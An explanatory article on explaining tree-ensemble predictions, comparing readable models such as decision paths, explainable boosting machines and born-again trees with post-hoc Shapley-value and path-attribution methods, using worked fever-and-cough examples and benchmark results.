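# Explaining tree ensembles by their decision paths or by SHAP and LIME

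## Decision trees, ensembles and ways to explain a prediction

A decision tree is a model that puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether a patient has a fever or an applicant earns more than a certain amount, until it reaches a prediction. A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many such trees, often several hundred. The two main kinds, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, are standard tools for tabular data, which has one row per case and one column per feature. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) lists finance, medicine, biology, advertising and public health among the fields that use these models.

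Tree ensembles were for a long time the most accurate models for tabular data, and in some settings they still compete with the best. Prior Labs, a company that builds tabular foundation models (neural networks trained in advance on many other tables), reports in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that these models have replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks. *Beyond IID* (2026), a comparison of 11 models on 142 datasets, found that tree ensembles and conventional neural networks were still ahead on large datasets and on tasks where the model must predict for a group absent from training, such as a new hospital. Prior Labs reports that its newest model has since narrowed that gap.

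For a single decision tree, the sequence of tests that led an input to its prediction is a kind of explanation. An ensemble can have hundreds of these sequences, one per tree, and practitioners usually use SHAP or LIME instead, which score the features after the model has made its prediction. Researchers disagree about which of these accounts is a good explanation, partly because they describe different things.

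### Growing a tree and predicting with it

Training starts with all the data in one node, the root. For each feature, the algorithm tries the thresholds that could divide the data in two, and scores each split by how much it would reduce the prediction error. It keeps the best split and repeats the search in each of the two new nodes until it reaches a limit such as a maximum depth. The search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split at each node without checking whether a worse one would have led to a better tree overall. It is done this way because there are normally too many possible trees to try them all, as Chen and Guestrin (2016) explain in *XGBoost*, the paper behind a popular boosting program.

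The leaves are the nodes where splitting stops. In a regression tree, which predicts a quantity, each leaf outputs the average outcome of the training cases that reached it. In a classification tree, each leaf outputs the most common class among those cases, or the share of each class. A new input starts at the root, takes the branch that fits its value at each test, and receives the output of the leaf it reaches. Its decision path is the sequence of tests it goes through.

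In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) formally state that every possible input satisfies the tests of exactly one path and gets that path's prediction, though they also point to published trees that break this rule by leaving some inputs with no path. A path is therefore a sufficient condition for the prediction as well as a record of how the tree reached it, so a tree translates directly into if-then rules, one per leaf. Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, show a tree that predicts household income from a spouse's education and self-identified class, and four sentences describe it completely.

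A still smaller tree is useful for comparing explanations. It is adapted from one that Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, presented to volunteers as a risk score for some disease. The root tests whether the patient has a fever. If not, the output is 0. If so, a second node tests for a cough, and the output is 80 with a cough and 0 without. Each of the four combinations of symptoms makes up a quarter of the training data, and the outcome in the data always equals the tree's output. One patient in four therefore has a score of 80 and the rest have 0, so the average is 20 at the root, 40 among patients with a fever and 80 among those with both symptoms. The original tree also tests for a cough in the branch without fever, but both leaves there hold tiny values that round to 0, so they are merged here, and the tree has three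 leaves.

The training algorithm has no reason to put fever rather than cough at the root of this tree. Before any split, the best single guess is 20, with a mean squared error of 1,200. Splitting on fever gives one group with no error and another with outcomes of 0 and 80, where the best guess is 40 and the error is 1,600. The mean error across both groups is 800, and splitting on cough gives the same figure. Exact ties like this are rare in real data, but *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) constructs a case in which two differently built trees with identical outputs are almost equally likely results of training.

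### Random forests, boosting and the raw score

A modest change in the training data can produce a quite different decision tree. A random forest reduces this instability by averaging over many trees. It grows each tree on a bootstrap sample, a set of cases drawn at random with replacement from the training data. The sample is as large as the original set but contains on average only about 63% of its distinct cases. This part of the method is called bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating. At each split the algorithm also considers only a random subset of the features, which stops a few strong features from dominating every tree and making the trees alike. To predict a quantity, the forest averages the predictions of its trees. To predict a class, the original method takes a vote among the trees. McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision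 Equivalence* that the widely used scikit-learn library instead uses the class probabilities in the leaves.

Boosting grows its trees one after another, each to correct what the earlier ones got wrong. In the formulation of Chen and Guestrin, the output for an input x is a plain sum over K trees,

f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x),

where each term is the score in the leaf that x reaches in that tree. At every round the algorithm adds the tree that most reduces the remaining loss plus a penalty for complexity. The best score for a leaf is −G / (H + λ), where G and H are the sums, over the training cases in the leaf, of the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the current prediction, and λ is a penalty on large scores. With half the squared error as the loss, the formula reduces to something familiar: the total leftover error in the leaf divided by the number of cases plus λ,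 or roughly the average leftover error, pulled a little toward zero.

Boosting programs also shrink each new tree's output by a factor, the learning rate, to limit the influence of any single tree. Suppose that boosting starts from a prediction of 0 on the fever-and-cough data, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no penalty. The first tree finds the pattern but adds only 8 for a patient with both symptoms, which leaves an error of 72. The second adds 7.2. After ten rounds, the model has ten trees with the same tests and predicts about 52, while one tree without shrinkage would predict 80. Further rounds bring the prediction gradually closer to 80.

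The raw score is the sum of the trees' outputs before any conversion. In regression it is usually the prediction itself. In two-class problems it is a logit, the logarithm of the odds. The model converts it to a probability p with the sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is the raw score (*ZKBoost*, 2026). A raw score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Raising the score from 0 to 1 therefore adds 23 percentage points, while raising it from 2 to 3 adds 7, so an explanation that divides the raw score among the features cannot be read as dividing up the probability.

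Ensembles are often more accurate than single trees, but they are harder to read. On the household survey, Liu and colleagues found that the four-rule tree accounted for 28% of the variance in new data, while a boosted ensemble of 500 trees, each six tests deep, accounted for 55%. Each of those trees can have 64 leaves, so writing out the ensemble as rules could take 32,000 sentences. In 2001, Leo Breiman, who developed the modern random forest, gave it an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

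### Local and global, read from the model or added afterwards

A global explanation describes a model's behaviour as a whole, and a local one accounts for a single prediction. For the fever-and-cough tree, "the risk is high only when both symptoms are present" is a global explanation, and the reason a particular patient scored 0 is a local one. For ensembles, the usual global explanation is a ranking of features. Lundberg and colleagues list three ways to produce one: adding up how much the splits on a feature reduced the error in training (split-based importance), counting those splits, or shuffling the feature's values and measuring how much worse the model predicts.

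Local methods for explaining trees came later than global ones and are fewer. In their 2019 paper, Lundberg and colleagues knew of only three: reporting the decision path, crediting features with the changes in the node average along that path, and applying a general method that runs the model many times on altered inputs. They dismissed the path alone as unhelpful for most models, particularly those with many trees. Local and global methods overlap, though, since they also explained a model globally by combining local explanations across a whole dataset.

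Explanations also differ in where they come from. A reader can get one directly from the model, by following a path or reading a list of rules, or can apply a separate method to the finished model, which gives a post-hoc explanation. Some post-hoc methods only feed the model inputs and record the outputs, while others compute their scores from the splits and case counts stored in the trees.

The choice between the two sources matters most to people who think post-hoc explanations mislead. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a model simple enough to read supplies its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes, while an explanation from a second model is not guaranteed to be. The usual reply is that readable models predict less well, which *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional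 Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (2025) attributes to the strong constraints on their structure. Rudin denies that the loss of accuracy is inevitable and holds that there is often no significant difference for structured data with meaningful features. A single small tree fell well short in the household survey, but that does not settle how common such cases are.

### Procedure and function

An explanation of a tree can describe its procedure or its function. The procedure is the computation the tree carries out on an input, including which tests it runs and in what order. The function is the mapping from inputs to outputs, however the tree computes it. Swapping the two tests in the fever-and-cough tree changes the procedure but not the function. The swapped tree tests for a cough at the root, outputs 0 if there is none, and otherwise tests for a fever.

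| Patient | Output of both trees | Path in the fever-first tree | Path in the cough-first tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 80 | fever, then cough | cough, then fever |
| Fever only | 0 | fever, then no cough | no cough |
| Cough only | 0 | no fever | cough, then no fever |
| Neither | 0 | no fever | no cough |

The two trees give the same output for every patient, but always by different paths. For a patient with neither symptom, the fever-first tree outputs 0 after testing only for fever, so an accurate record of its procedure mentions only the missing fever. The absence of a cough would also guarantee a 0, whatever the patient's temperature. This is a property of the function that both trees compute, so it holds for both, even though only the cough-first tree uses it for this patient.

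McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, use the same pair of trees in abstract form to argue that a decision tree can mislead its readers. It represents a classifier together with a "particular way of evaluating the classifier", and the second part may be arbitrary. It can have practical effects all the same. If nobody has taken the patient's temperature and there is no cough, the fever-first tree is stuck at its root, while the cough-first tree returns 0. (XGBoost avoids the dead end by learning a default branch at each split for missing values. The default branch can still lead two equivalent trees to different answers when a value is missing.)

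They also measured how common such duplicates are. For four datasets, they collected all the small trees whose training objective came within a set margin of the best and counted the distinct functions among them. On COMPAS, a dataset about rearrest after prison, an average of 12,785 trees represented 2,135 functions; on a dataset about shopping coupons, 666 trees represented 55. Much of the duplication was trivial, but removing that part still left 3,913 trees for COMPAS, or nearly two for each function. A practitioner who deploys one of these trees has often picked one of several procedures that the data support equally well.

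McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues define two trees as decision equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input, including inputs unlike any in the training data. This condition is strict but fairly easy to check. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) gives a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the trees. It compares each path in one tree with the paths in the other that end in a different output, and checks whether any input could satisfy both. In the example, the path to 80 requires both symptoms and every path to 0 requires the absence of one, so no patient fits a conflicting pair. Finding the smallest tree for a given function is much harder. That problem is NP-hard, and no polynomial-time method for it is known.

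The strictness matters because an explanation can match a model's outputs on the available data and still get the function wrong. Rudin gives the example of models that predict rearrest. Most use age and criminal history and don't explicitly use race, but both features correlate with race in the data, so an explanatory model that used race could reproduce the predictions fairly accurately. It would still get both the procedure and the function wrong, because changing only the race in a person's record would change the explanatory model's output but not the original's.

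The distinction also applies to ensembles, because swapping the tests inside one tree of a forest changes that tree's paths but leaves the forest's output the same for every input. It applies, too, to the four main views of what a good explanation of a prediction is. On the first view, the explanation should be the model itself, in a form simple enough to read, which for a single tree means the decision path. On the second, it should be a number for each feature, its Shapley value, which is the feature's average effect on the output over all orders of revealing the features. On the third, which is the approach behind LIME, it should be read from a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one near the input in question. On the fourth, the logical view that Izza and colleagues defend, it should be a sufficient reason, a set of feature values that fixes the prediction whatever the other features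 are, and from which nothing can be dropped.

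## The case for reading the model itself

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case for models that people can read directly. She objects to any model too complicated for a person to follow, such as an unrestricted forest of several hundred trees, and to any model that its owner keeps secret. Her main concern is high-stakes decisions, such as those in criminal justice and healthcare.

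### Why a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin defines an explanation as a second, simpler model that reproduces most of the first one's behaviour. If the second model agreed with the first on every input, it could replace the original. When people still need the original, the explanation must differ from it on some inputs, and they usually cannot tell which. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten. Rudin concludes that someone who cannot identify those cases has no good reason to trust the explanation or the model it explains.

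The argument works for explanations that are themselves models, but not all explanations are. "Without a cough, the score is 0" is true of the fever-and-cough tree, although it covers only half of the patients and could not replace the tree. A Shapley value is calculated from the model's outputs and makes no prediction for any other input. Such explanations can be incomplete or easy to misread without being false.

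Rudin also objects that incomplete explanations can leave out what the reader needs. In her example from image recognition, a heat map marks the pixels that influenced a classifier. For a photograph of a Siberian husky, the map of evidence for "husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps show where the relevant pixels are but not how the classifier used them. She would prefer to call such results summaries of predictions, or trends, rather than explanations.

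### Examples from courts and hospitals

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the proprietary risk score behind the rearrest dataset mentioned earlier. US courts use it in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to explain the scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not appear to be linear, so a linear explanation could give weight to race even if COMPAS does not. COMPAS may therefore be a real instance of the problem described earlier. Because the formula is secret, nobody outside the company can read it to find out.

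The COMPAS score also depends on more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all surveys will contain an error, and Rudin cites evidence that such errors have affected bail decisions. The score also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to account for that themselves, but they have no way of knowing how much it should change the score.

For comparison, Rudin gives a model that the CORELS algorithm learned from data on Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Its true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS. This is good evidence against paying for a secret score, but it has little bearing on tree ensembles, because experts designed COMPAS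 by hand and she thinks it would count as interpretable if the company published it.

In Rudin's main medical example, researchers found that a neural network for chest X-rays was using the word "portable" in the images, which identifies a type of X-ray machine. A network that relies on such a clue may fail when a hospital buys new equipment. Rudin says that an interpretable model would have exposed the problem, but that a black box with an explanation would have too. The example therefore supports inspecting models more than it supports any particular method of inspection.

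Doctors already use many scoring systems, which are readable models that add a few points for each risk factor. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, show one that predicts stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. Good scoring systems are hard to design by hand, and one of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months adding and removing variables and rounding the weights. The RiskSLIM algorithm, from Rudin's group, searches directly for the best set of whole-number points, with a penalty for each factor included.

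Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require companies to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. The effect of either rule would depend on how often interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes.

### Many models that fit equally well

She expects them to be common because of the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. Because data are finite, many models that make different predictions can often fit them about equally well. If the set is large and varied, simple functions can probably approximate some of its members, and those functions may belong to the set too. As a sign that this happens often, she points out that random forests, neural networks and other dissimilar methods frequently perform about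 equally well on the same data.

Rudin presents this as a conjecture. A large set of accurate models is more likely to include a readable one, but does not guarantee it. The set is larger for someone who will give up one percentage point of accuracy than for someone who will give up only a tenth of a point. Rudin and Carlson make the stronger claim that one can "pretty much always" find a model that is both accurate and interpretable.

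The practical evidence in Rudin's paper comes from two projects. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that told entrants to build a black box for predicting credit default and then explain it. She reports that interpretable models did just as well on these data, and a readable additive model she had helped build won one of the prizes. In a project on New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable results helped the team correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did. Benchmarks on fixed datasets cannot measure that improvement.

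### Explainable boosting machines

Boosted trees can be made readable by limiting what each tree may use. In an explainable boosting machine (EBM), *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* notes, each tree depends on at most two features. The whole model then has a simple form, which Koike (2026), in *BAM*, writes as

g(y) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here β₀ is a constant, each fᵢ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of features. Most pairs have no surface. The terms add up to the raw score, and g converts the prediction y to that scale.

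Training goes through the features in turn:

1. Start from a constant prediction and take the first feature.
2. Fit a few shallow trees to the current errors, each on a different random sample of the cases, and let them split only on this feature.
3. Average these trees, multiply the result by a small learning rate and add it to the feature's curve.
4. Go on to the next feature. After the last one, return to the first, and repeat for many rounds.
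5. Keep the finished curves, rank the pairs of features by how much each would reduce the remaining error, and boost the best pairs in the same way.

The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that bagging shallow trees on one feature at a time, as in the second step, generally gave better results. The last step ranks pairs using an algorithm called FAST.

On the fever-and-cough data, the constant is the overall average of 20. Patients with a fever average 40 and those without average 0, so the fever curve approaches +20 for a fever and −20 for none. The cough curve does the same. With these two curves alone, the model predicts 60 for a patient with both symptoms, 20 for a patient with one and −20 for a patient with neither. The correct scores are 80, 0 and 0. No pair of curves can reproduce these scores, because a cough raises the score only in patients who also have a fever.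 A term for the combination of fever and cough then removes the remaining errors.

| Patient | Constant | Fever | Cough | Pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 20 | +20 | +20 | +20 | 80 |
| Fever only | 20 | +20 | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| Cough only | 20 | −20 | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| Neither | 20 | −20 | −20 | +20 | 0 |

The trees are no longer needed after training. A tree that tests only age is a step function of age, and the sum of 500 such trees is too, so it fits in one table or one plot. To make a prediction, the program looks up one value per term and adds them. Someone who reads the curves and surfaces knows the function exactly, at every input, without following the path through any tree. Two EBMs with different trees but the same curves look identical to this reader. For a patient with neither symptom, the table lists three contributions that cancel the constant, while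 the fever-first tree from the previous section stops after a single test.

The sum can be written in more than one way. For example, a constant of 0, two flat curves and a pair term worth 80 for patients with both symptoms would give the same totals. The table follows a common convention in which every curve averages zero over the data and the pair term contains only what the curves cannot express. The model determines a patient's total, but the share assigned to fever depends partly on this convention.

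Koike also doubts that the plots are as readable as their supporters claim. The learned surfaces often have irregular contours and sharp local jumps, which a specialist cannot easily check against what is known about the subject. There can also be many plots. The default setting in Koike's experiments allows five pairs per feature, so a dataset with 13 features can produce 13 curves and 65 surfaces. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) reports an average of 3,273 table cells per EBM across 40 datasets, against 1,708 leaves per XGBoost model. This count makes EBMs look harder to read than they are, since neighbouring cells form a curve that is readable at a glance. But it does show that an EBM need not be small, and that it is readable because of how its numbers are arranged.

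Koike's alternative replaces the free-form surfaces with 15 smooth hills or valleys, each a function of two features. On a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals, its typical error (root mean squared error) was 66.0, compared with 99.8 for an EBM with single-feature curves and 49.4 for one with pairs. The smoother model achieved about two thirds of the error reduction that pairs provide, with far less to inspect.

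### Sums of small trees

Another way to make an ensemble readable is to keep the trees but use very few of them. Fast interpretable greedy-tree sums (FIGS), a method by Tan, Singh and colleagues (2022), avoids the repeated splits that a single decision tree needs to represent a sum. Suppose the outcome is 1 point if X₁ is positive, plus 1 point if X₂ and X₃ are both positive. Two separate trees can express this with three splits. A single tree needs at least five, because it must test X₂ and X₃ under both branches of the X₁ split. In general the numbers of leaves multiply, so a single tree needs 64 leaves to replace three unrelated trees with four leaves each. The repeated subtrees also leave fewer training cases in each leaf, which makes the predictions less reliable.

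FIGS starts with no trees. At each step it calculates the errors of the current sum of trees and considers every possible next split, either in a leaf of an existing tree or at the root of a new one. It makes the split that reduces the error most and stops at a fixed number of splits. A person can make a prediction by following one path in each tree and adding up the leaf values. Unlike an EBM, the finished model still has decision paths, and there are few enough to follow by hand.

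Tan and colleagues found that FIGS usually predicted better than other rule-based methods when all had very few splits. On two of the larger datasets, about credit and rearrest, FIGS with fewer than 15 splits beat a random forest of 100 trees. On three datasets from children's emergency care, it reached up to 20% higher specificity than a single greedy tree at the same sensitivity, meaning it raised fewer false alarms while catching as many real cases. On a small diabetes dataset, it began to overfit as it gained more splits. To compete with random forests and XGBoost more widely, the team averaged many FIGS models, which improves the predictions but again produces a large ensemble that is hard to read.

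### Rewriting a forest as one tree

EBMs and FIGS restrict the model before training, while born-again trees start from a finished forest. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) look for the smallest single tree that outputs the same class as the forest for every possible input. If they find it, they have the kind of explanation Rudin's argument describes, one that matches the model everywhere and can replace it.

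Their method first collects every threshold that the forest uses. If its trees split age at 30, 45 and 60, age has four intervals, and the thresholds of all the features together divide the space of inputs into boxes. The forest's vote cannot change inside a box. The algorithm then works out the depth of the best tree for each region made of neighbouring boxes. A region where all the boxes have the same class needs no test, so its depth is 0. For any other region,

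depth(region) = 1 + the smallest value, over all possible splits, of max(depth(left part), depth(right part)).

The algorithm stores its answers for small regions so that it doesn't have to repeat the work in larger ones. The number of boxes still grows very fast. Ten features with nine thresholds each give ten billion. The problem is NP-hard, and so is checking whether a proposed tree matches the forest, but Vidal and colleagues found optimal solutions for a range of real datasets.

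In the worst case, a born-again tree is as deep as all the trees of the forest put together, though the average depth in the experiments was generally lower. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) notes that born-again trees also contain many regions that do not help to classify any samples. Pruning these regions makes the tree smaller, but the tree no longer matches the forest wherever pruning changes the predicted class.

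A born-again tree computes the same function as the forest by a different procedure. Its decision paths may test features in an order that no tree in the forest used. If a hospital keeps running the forest and consults the new tree only for explanations, a path gives conditions under which the forest always makes that prediction, but it doesn't show how the forest computed it. If the hospital runs the new tree instead, the path also shows how the model computed the prediction.

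### Optimal sparse trees and extracted rules

Small trees from the standard algorithm have a reputation for inaccuracy, which Rudin attributes partly to greedy training. Suppose the risk were high for patients with either fever or cough but not both. Splitting on either symptom would leave the same average risk on both sides. Because neither split brings an immediate gain, a greedy algorithm may stop there or split on something irrelevant, even though a tree with four leaves would be perfect.

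Optimal methods compare whole trees. Rudin and Carlson give the quantity to minimise as

share of training cases misclassified + C × number of leaves,

where C is the amount of error one would accept to save a leaf. Take the original fever-and-cough tree and call a score of 80 high risk. With C at 0.01, the three-leaf tree costs 0.03, while a single leaf that always predicts low risk costs 0.26, since it is wrong about a quarter of patients. If C is above 0.125, the single leaf is better. The cough-first tree also costs 0.03, so even an optimal method can leave the order of the tests arbitrary.

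Finding the best tree without trying every candidate requires mathematical bounds that rule out large groups of trees at once. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested one such method, generalized optimal sparse decision trees (GOSDT), on 79 classification datasets. Its trees were much smaller than greedy ones but slightly less accurate, and they took roughly 100 times as long to train. Optimising the tree therefore made it easier to read but did not make it as accurate as an ensemble. In their earlier experiments, Tan and colleagues could not run GOSDT on datasets of the size they used.

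Rule extraction takes rules from an ensemble. The best-known method, RuleFit, grows a set of trees and turns the tests leading to each node into a yes-or-no feature, such as "has a fever and a cough". It then fits a linear model to these rules and the original features, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. In Krishnamoorthy's experiments, an average of 131 terms remained, and a typical rule had three or four conditions. Such a model is much shorter than a boosted ensemble, but still long for a person to read in full.

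Vidal and colleagues point out that most extraction methods do not guarantee that the rules reproduce the ensemble's function. Such rules are open to Rudin's objection if they are used to explain an ensemble that remains in service, but not if they replace it, in which case they should be judged by how well they predict.

### What readability costs in accuracy

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 have mixed results. Krishnamoorthy compared EBMs and RuleFit with tuned boosted trees on 24 real two-class datasets. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Among the boosted trees, LightGBM averaged 0.9094 and XGBoost 0.9079, while the EBM averaged 0.9080 and RuleFit 0.9003. On this evidence, restricting the trees to one or two features barely lowers AUC, and reducing the ensemble to about 130 terms lowers it by less than 0.01. Across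 all 40 datasets, including 16 synthetic ones, the EBM had the best average rank.

TabArena, a regularly updated benchmark with 51 curated datasets, is less favourable. *Position* (2026) describes how it combines the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. *TabAbax* (2026), a report on a new tabular foundation model, reproduces the ratings as of October 2026, with an untuned random forest fixed at 1,000.

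| Method | Default settings | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 1,361 | 1,389 |
| LightGBM | 1,184 | 1,368 |
| XGBoost | 1,209 | 1,336 |
| EBM | 1,192 | 1,220 |
| Random forest | 1,000 | 1,138 |

With default settings, the EBM is level with LightGBM and XGBoost but well behind CatBoost, a third boosting program. Tuning adds 127 Elo points to XGBoost and 184 to LightGBM, but only 28 to the EBM. Tuned XGBoost leads the tuned EBM by 116 points, which on the usual Elo scale means that the EBM would predict better on about one dataset in three. The tuned EBM would beat a tuned random forest on about six in ten. The benchmark's first edition, in *TabArena* (2025), shows the same pattern, with EBMs and LightGBM almost equal by default and far apart after tuning.

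Elo ratings reflect how often one model beats another, but not by how much. TabArena also reports how far each method falls short of the best one on each dataset. On average, the gap was 21.2% for the tuned EBM and 18.1% for tuned XGBoost. The two benchmarks use different datasets and tuning procedures, and TabArena includes regression and problems with more than two classes, which may be why their results differ. Together they support Rudin's more careful claim that the difference is often insignificant, but not the stronger claim that an equally accurate readable model almost always exists.

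Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets but did not include unrestricted boosting. EBMs came first in both regression and classification. In classification their lead was slight, and most of the other methods could not be ranked reliably, as one would expect if many different models fit about equally well. In regression the methods fell into clear tiers, with single trees and linear models well below the EBM. Someone who finds an EBM's plots too complicated may therefore lose considerably more accuracy by choosing a simpler model in regression than in classification.

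Rudin defined the Rashomon set as the models whose accuracy is close to that of boosted trees, but foundation models have since overtaken boosted trees. In the October 2026 ratings, the best foundation model scored 1,957. Even a tuned and ensembled EBM, at 1,254, would beat it on fewer than one dataset in fifty. If the set is redefined as the models close in accuracy to the best foundation model, it is smaller and less likely to contain a readable model.

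Foundation models may also help improve readable models. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) fit a foundation model to the data, extracted the interactions that most affect its predictions, and used them as terms in an additive model. This consistently improved the additive model's predictions. The opaque model serves only as a guide during development, a use that Rudin accepts.

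### Tasks that need higher-order interactions

Some functions cannot be written as a sum of curves and pairwise surfaces. Suppose the risk is high when a patient has an odd number of three symptoms. Knowing any two of them does not help predict the risk, since the third can always reverse the answer, so every curve and surface would be flat. A tree that tests all three symptoms can represent this function. Critics of additive models argue that real tasks can contain effects of this kind, which an EBM would miss and an unrestricted ensemble could use.

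Additive models can include terms for three or more features, but the number of possible terms soon becomes unmanageable. *InstaSHAP* (2025) notes that the number of interactions among up to k of d features grows like d to the power k. Twenty features have 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 groups of four. Larger terms are also harder to plot, since a term for two features fits in one heat map but a term for three needs a stack of them.

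*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off on bicycle-rental data, using additive models built from neural networks. Accuracy was 91.6% with pairs of interacting features, 91.8% with triples and 93.0% with groups of four. It also computed explanations of individual predictions that come with a mathematical guarantee, and the average time for one rose from about four minutes with pairs to 15 with triples. With groups of four, only 32% of cases produced a usable explanation within an hour. Triples and groups of four improved accuracy on this dataset, but the gain was small compared with Koike's bicycle-rental experiment, where adding pairs halved the error.

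An unrestricted ensemble does not always learn higher-order effects either. In one of Krishnamoorthy's synthetic datasets, the outcome depends on parity (whether a count is odd or even) in two groups of three features, much like the example with three symptoms. All six models in the comparison, including XGBoost and LightGBM, scored between 0.50 and 0.52, about the same as guessing (0.50). Boosted trees can represent the pattern, but their greedy training gets no signal from the first split. On another synthetic dataset, with two important pairs among 100 features, the EBM scored 0.956 and XGBoost 0.881. The EBM's restriction to pairs helped, probably because it left the model fewer ways to fit noise.

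The objection is also specific to additive models. A FIGS tree or an optimal sparse tree can test three or four features along one path, so it can express higher-order interactions and remain readable if only a few of them matter. The hardest case for Rudin's position is a task with many such interactions, each contributing a little to the prediction. An additive model has no terms for them, a small tree cannot include them all, and a born-again tree that did could be too large to read.

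## The case for Shapley values and TreeSHAP

Rudin would rather not use large ensembles for important decisions, but many organisations already run them and need to explain single predictions. The 500-tree model of household income described earlier runs up to 3,000 tests per prediction, many of them on the same few features, which is why Lundberg and colleagues dismiss decision paths as explanations of ensembles. They want to replace the long list of tests with one number per feature, and they argue for using Shapley values to choose those numbers.

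### Crediting features along the path

Path attribution takes the least computation of the ways to assign credit to features. Each node of a tree has a mean output, calculated from the training cases that reached it. As an input moves down its path, this mean changes at every split, and the method credits the change to the feature tested there. Ando Saabas described this in a 2014 blog post about random forests, so many people call it the Saabas method.

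In the fever-and-cough tree, the prediction for a patient with both symptoms starts at the root average of 20, rises to 40 after the fever test and to 80 after the cough test. Fever gets +20 and cough gets +40, which add to the starting 20 to give the output of 80. If a path tests the same feature several times, the feature gets the sum of those changes. For an ensemble, the method combines the credits the same way the model combines its trees. It needs only one pass down each tree.

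If the tree tests for a cough first, the credits switch to +20 for cough and +40 for fever, although the two trees give every patient the same score. The gap widens in deeper trees. Suppose a score of 80 required five symptoms instead of two, each present in half of the patients independently of the others. The averages along the path would be 2.5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80, so the symptom tested first would get 2.5 and the one tested last would get 40, even though all five are equally necessary. Lundberg and colleagues find this bias particularly troubling because greedy training tends to put the most useful features near the root, where they get the least credit.

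Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, raise a further objection by changing the model slightly. In the new model, a cough adds 10 points whether or not the patient has a fever, so the score is 90 with both symptoms, 10 with a cough alone and 0 otherwise. Cough is now the better first split, so it moves to the root. The averages along the path are 25, 50 and 90, which gives cough +25 and fever +40. Cough matters more in the new model than in the old one, but its credit has fallen from 40 to 25. The fall is due entirely to the test's new position, since cough would have received 45 if it had stayed second.

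### Averaging over every order

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) applies his solution to predictions by treating the features as players and the model's output as the winnings. This requires a value function v, which gives the output when only some of the features are known. For the patient with both symptoms, v is 20 when nothing is known, 40 when only the fever is known, 40 when only the cough is known, and 80 when both are known.

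The Shapley value of feature i, in a model with M features, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in output when i joins the features already known. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features of S come before i. With two features there are two orders, each with a weight of one half:

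- Fever: ½ × (40 − 20) + ½ × (80 − 40) = 30
- Cough: ½ × (40 − 20) + ½ × (80 − 40) = 30

The same calculation for the other patients gives the scores below, with fever first in each pair.

| Patient | Path attribution, fever-first tree | Path attribution, cough-first tree | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | +20, +40 | +40, +20 | +30, +30 |
| Fever only | +20, −40 | 0, −20 | +10, −30 |
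| Cough only | −20, 0 | −40, +20 | −30, +10 |
| Neither | −20, 0 | 0, −20 | −10, −10 |

Each Shapley value in the table is the average of the two path attributions. Lundberg and colleagues explain that path attribution introduces the features only in the order the tree tests them, while a Shapley value averages over all orders. For a forest with one tree of each kind, path attribution would also give 30 and 30.

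They turn this observation into a theorem by proving that path attributions equal Shapley values in an infinite ensemble of completely random, fully grown trees on yes-or-no features. This is because every path in such a tree tests all the features once, in a random order, so each tree supplies the credits for one order. Across infinitely many trees, every order turns up equally often, so the average over trees equals the average over orders. Real ensembles meet none of these conditions, since they have finitely many trees, choose their splits greedily and stop growing early. The theorem therefore explains why path attribution can come close to Shapley values in a large forest, but doesn't guarantee it for any particular model.

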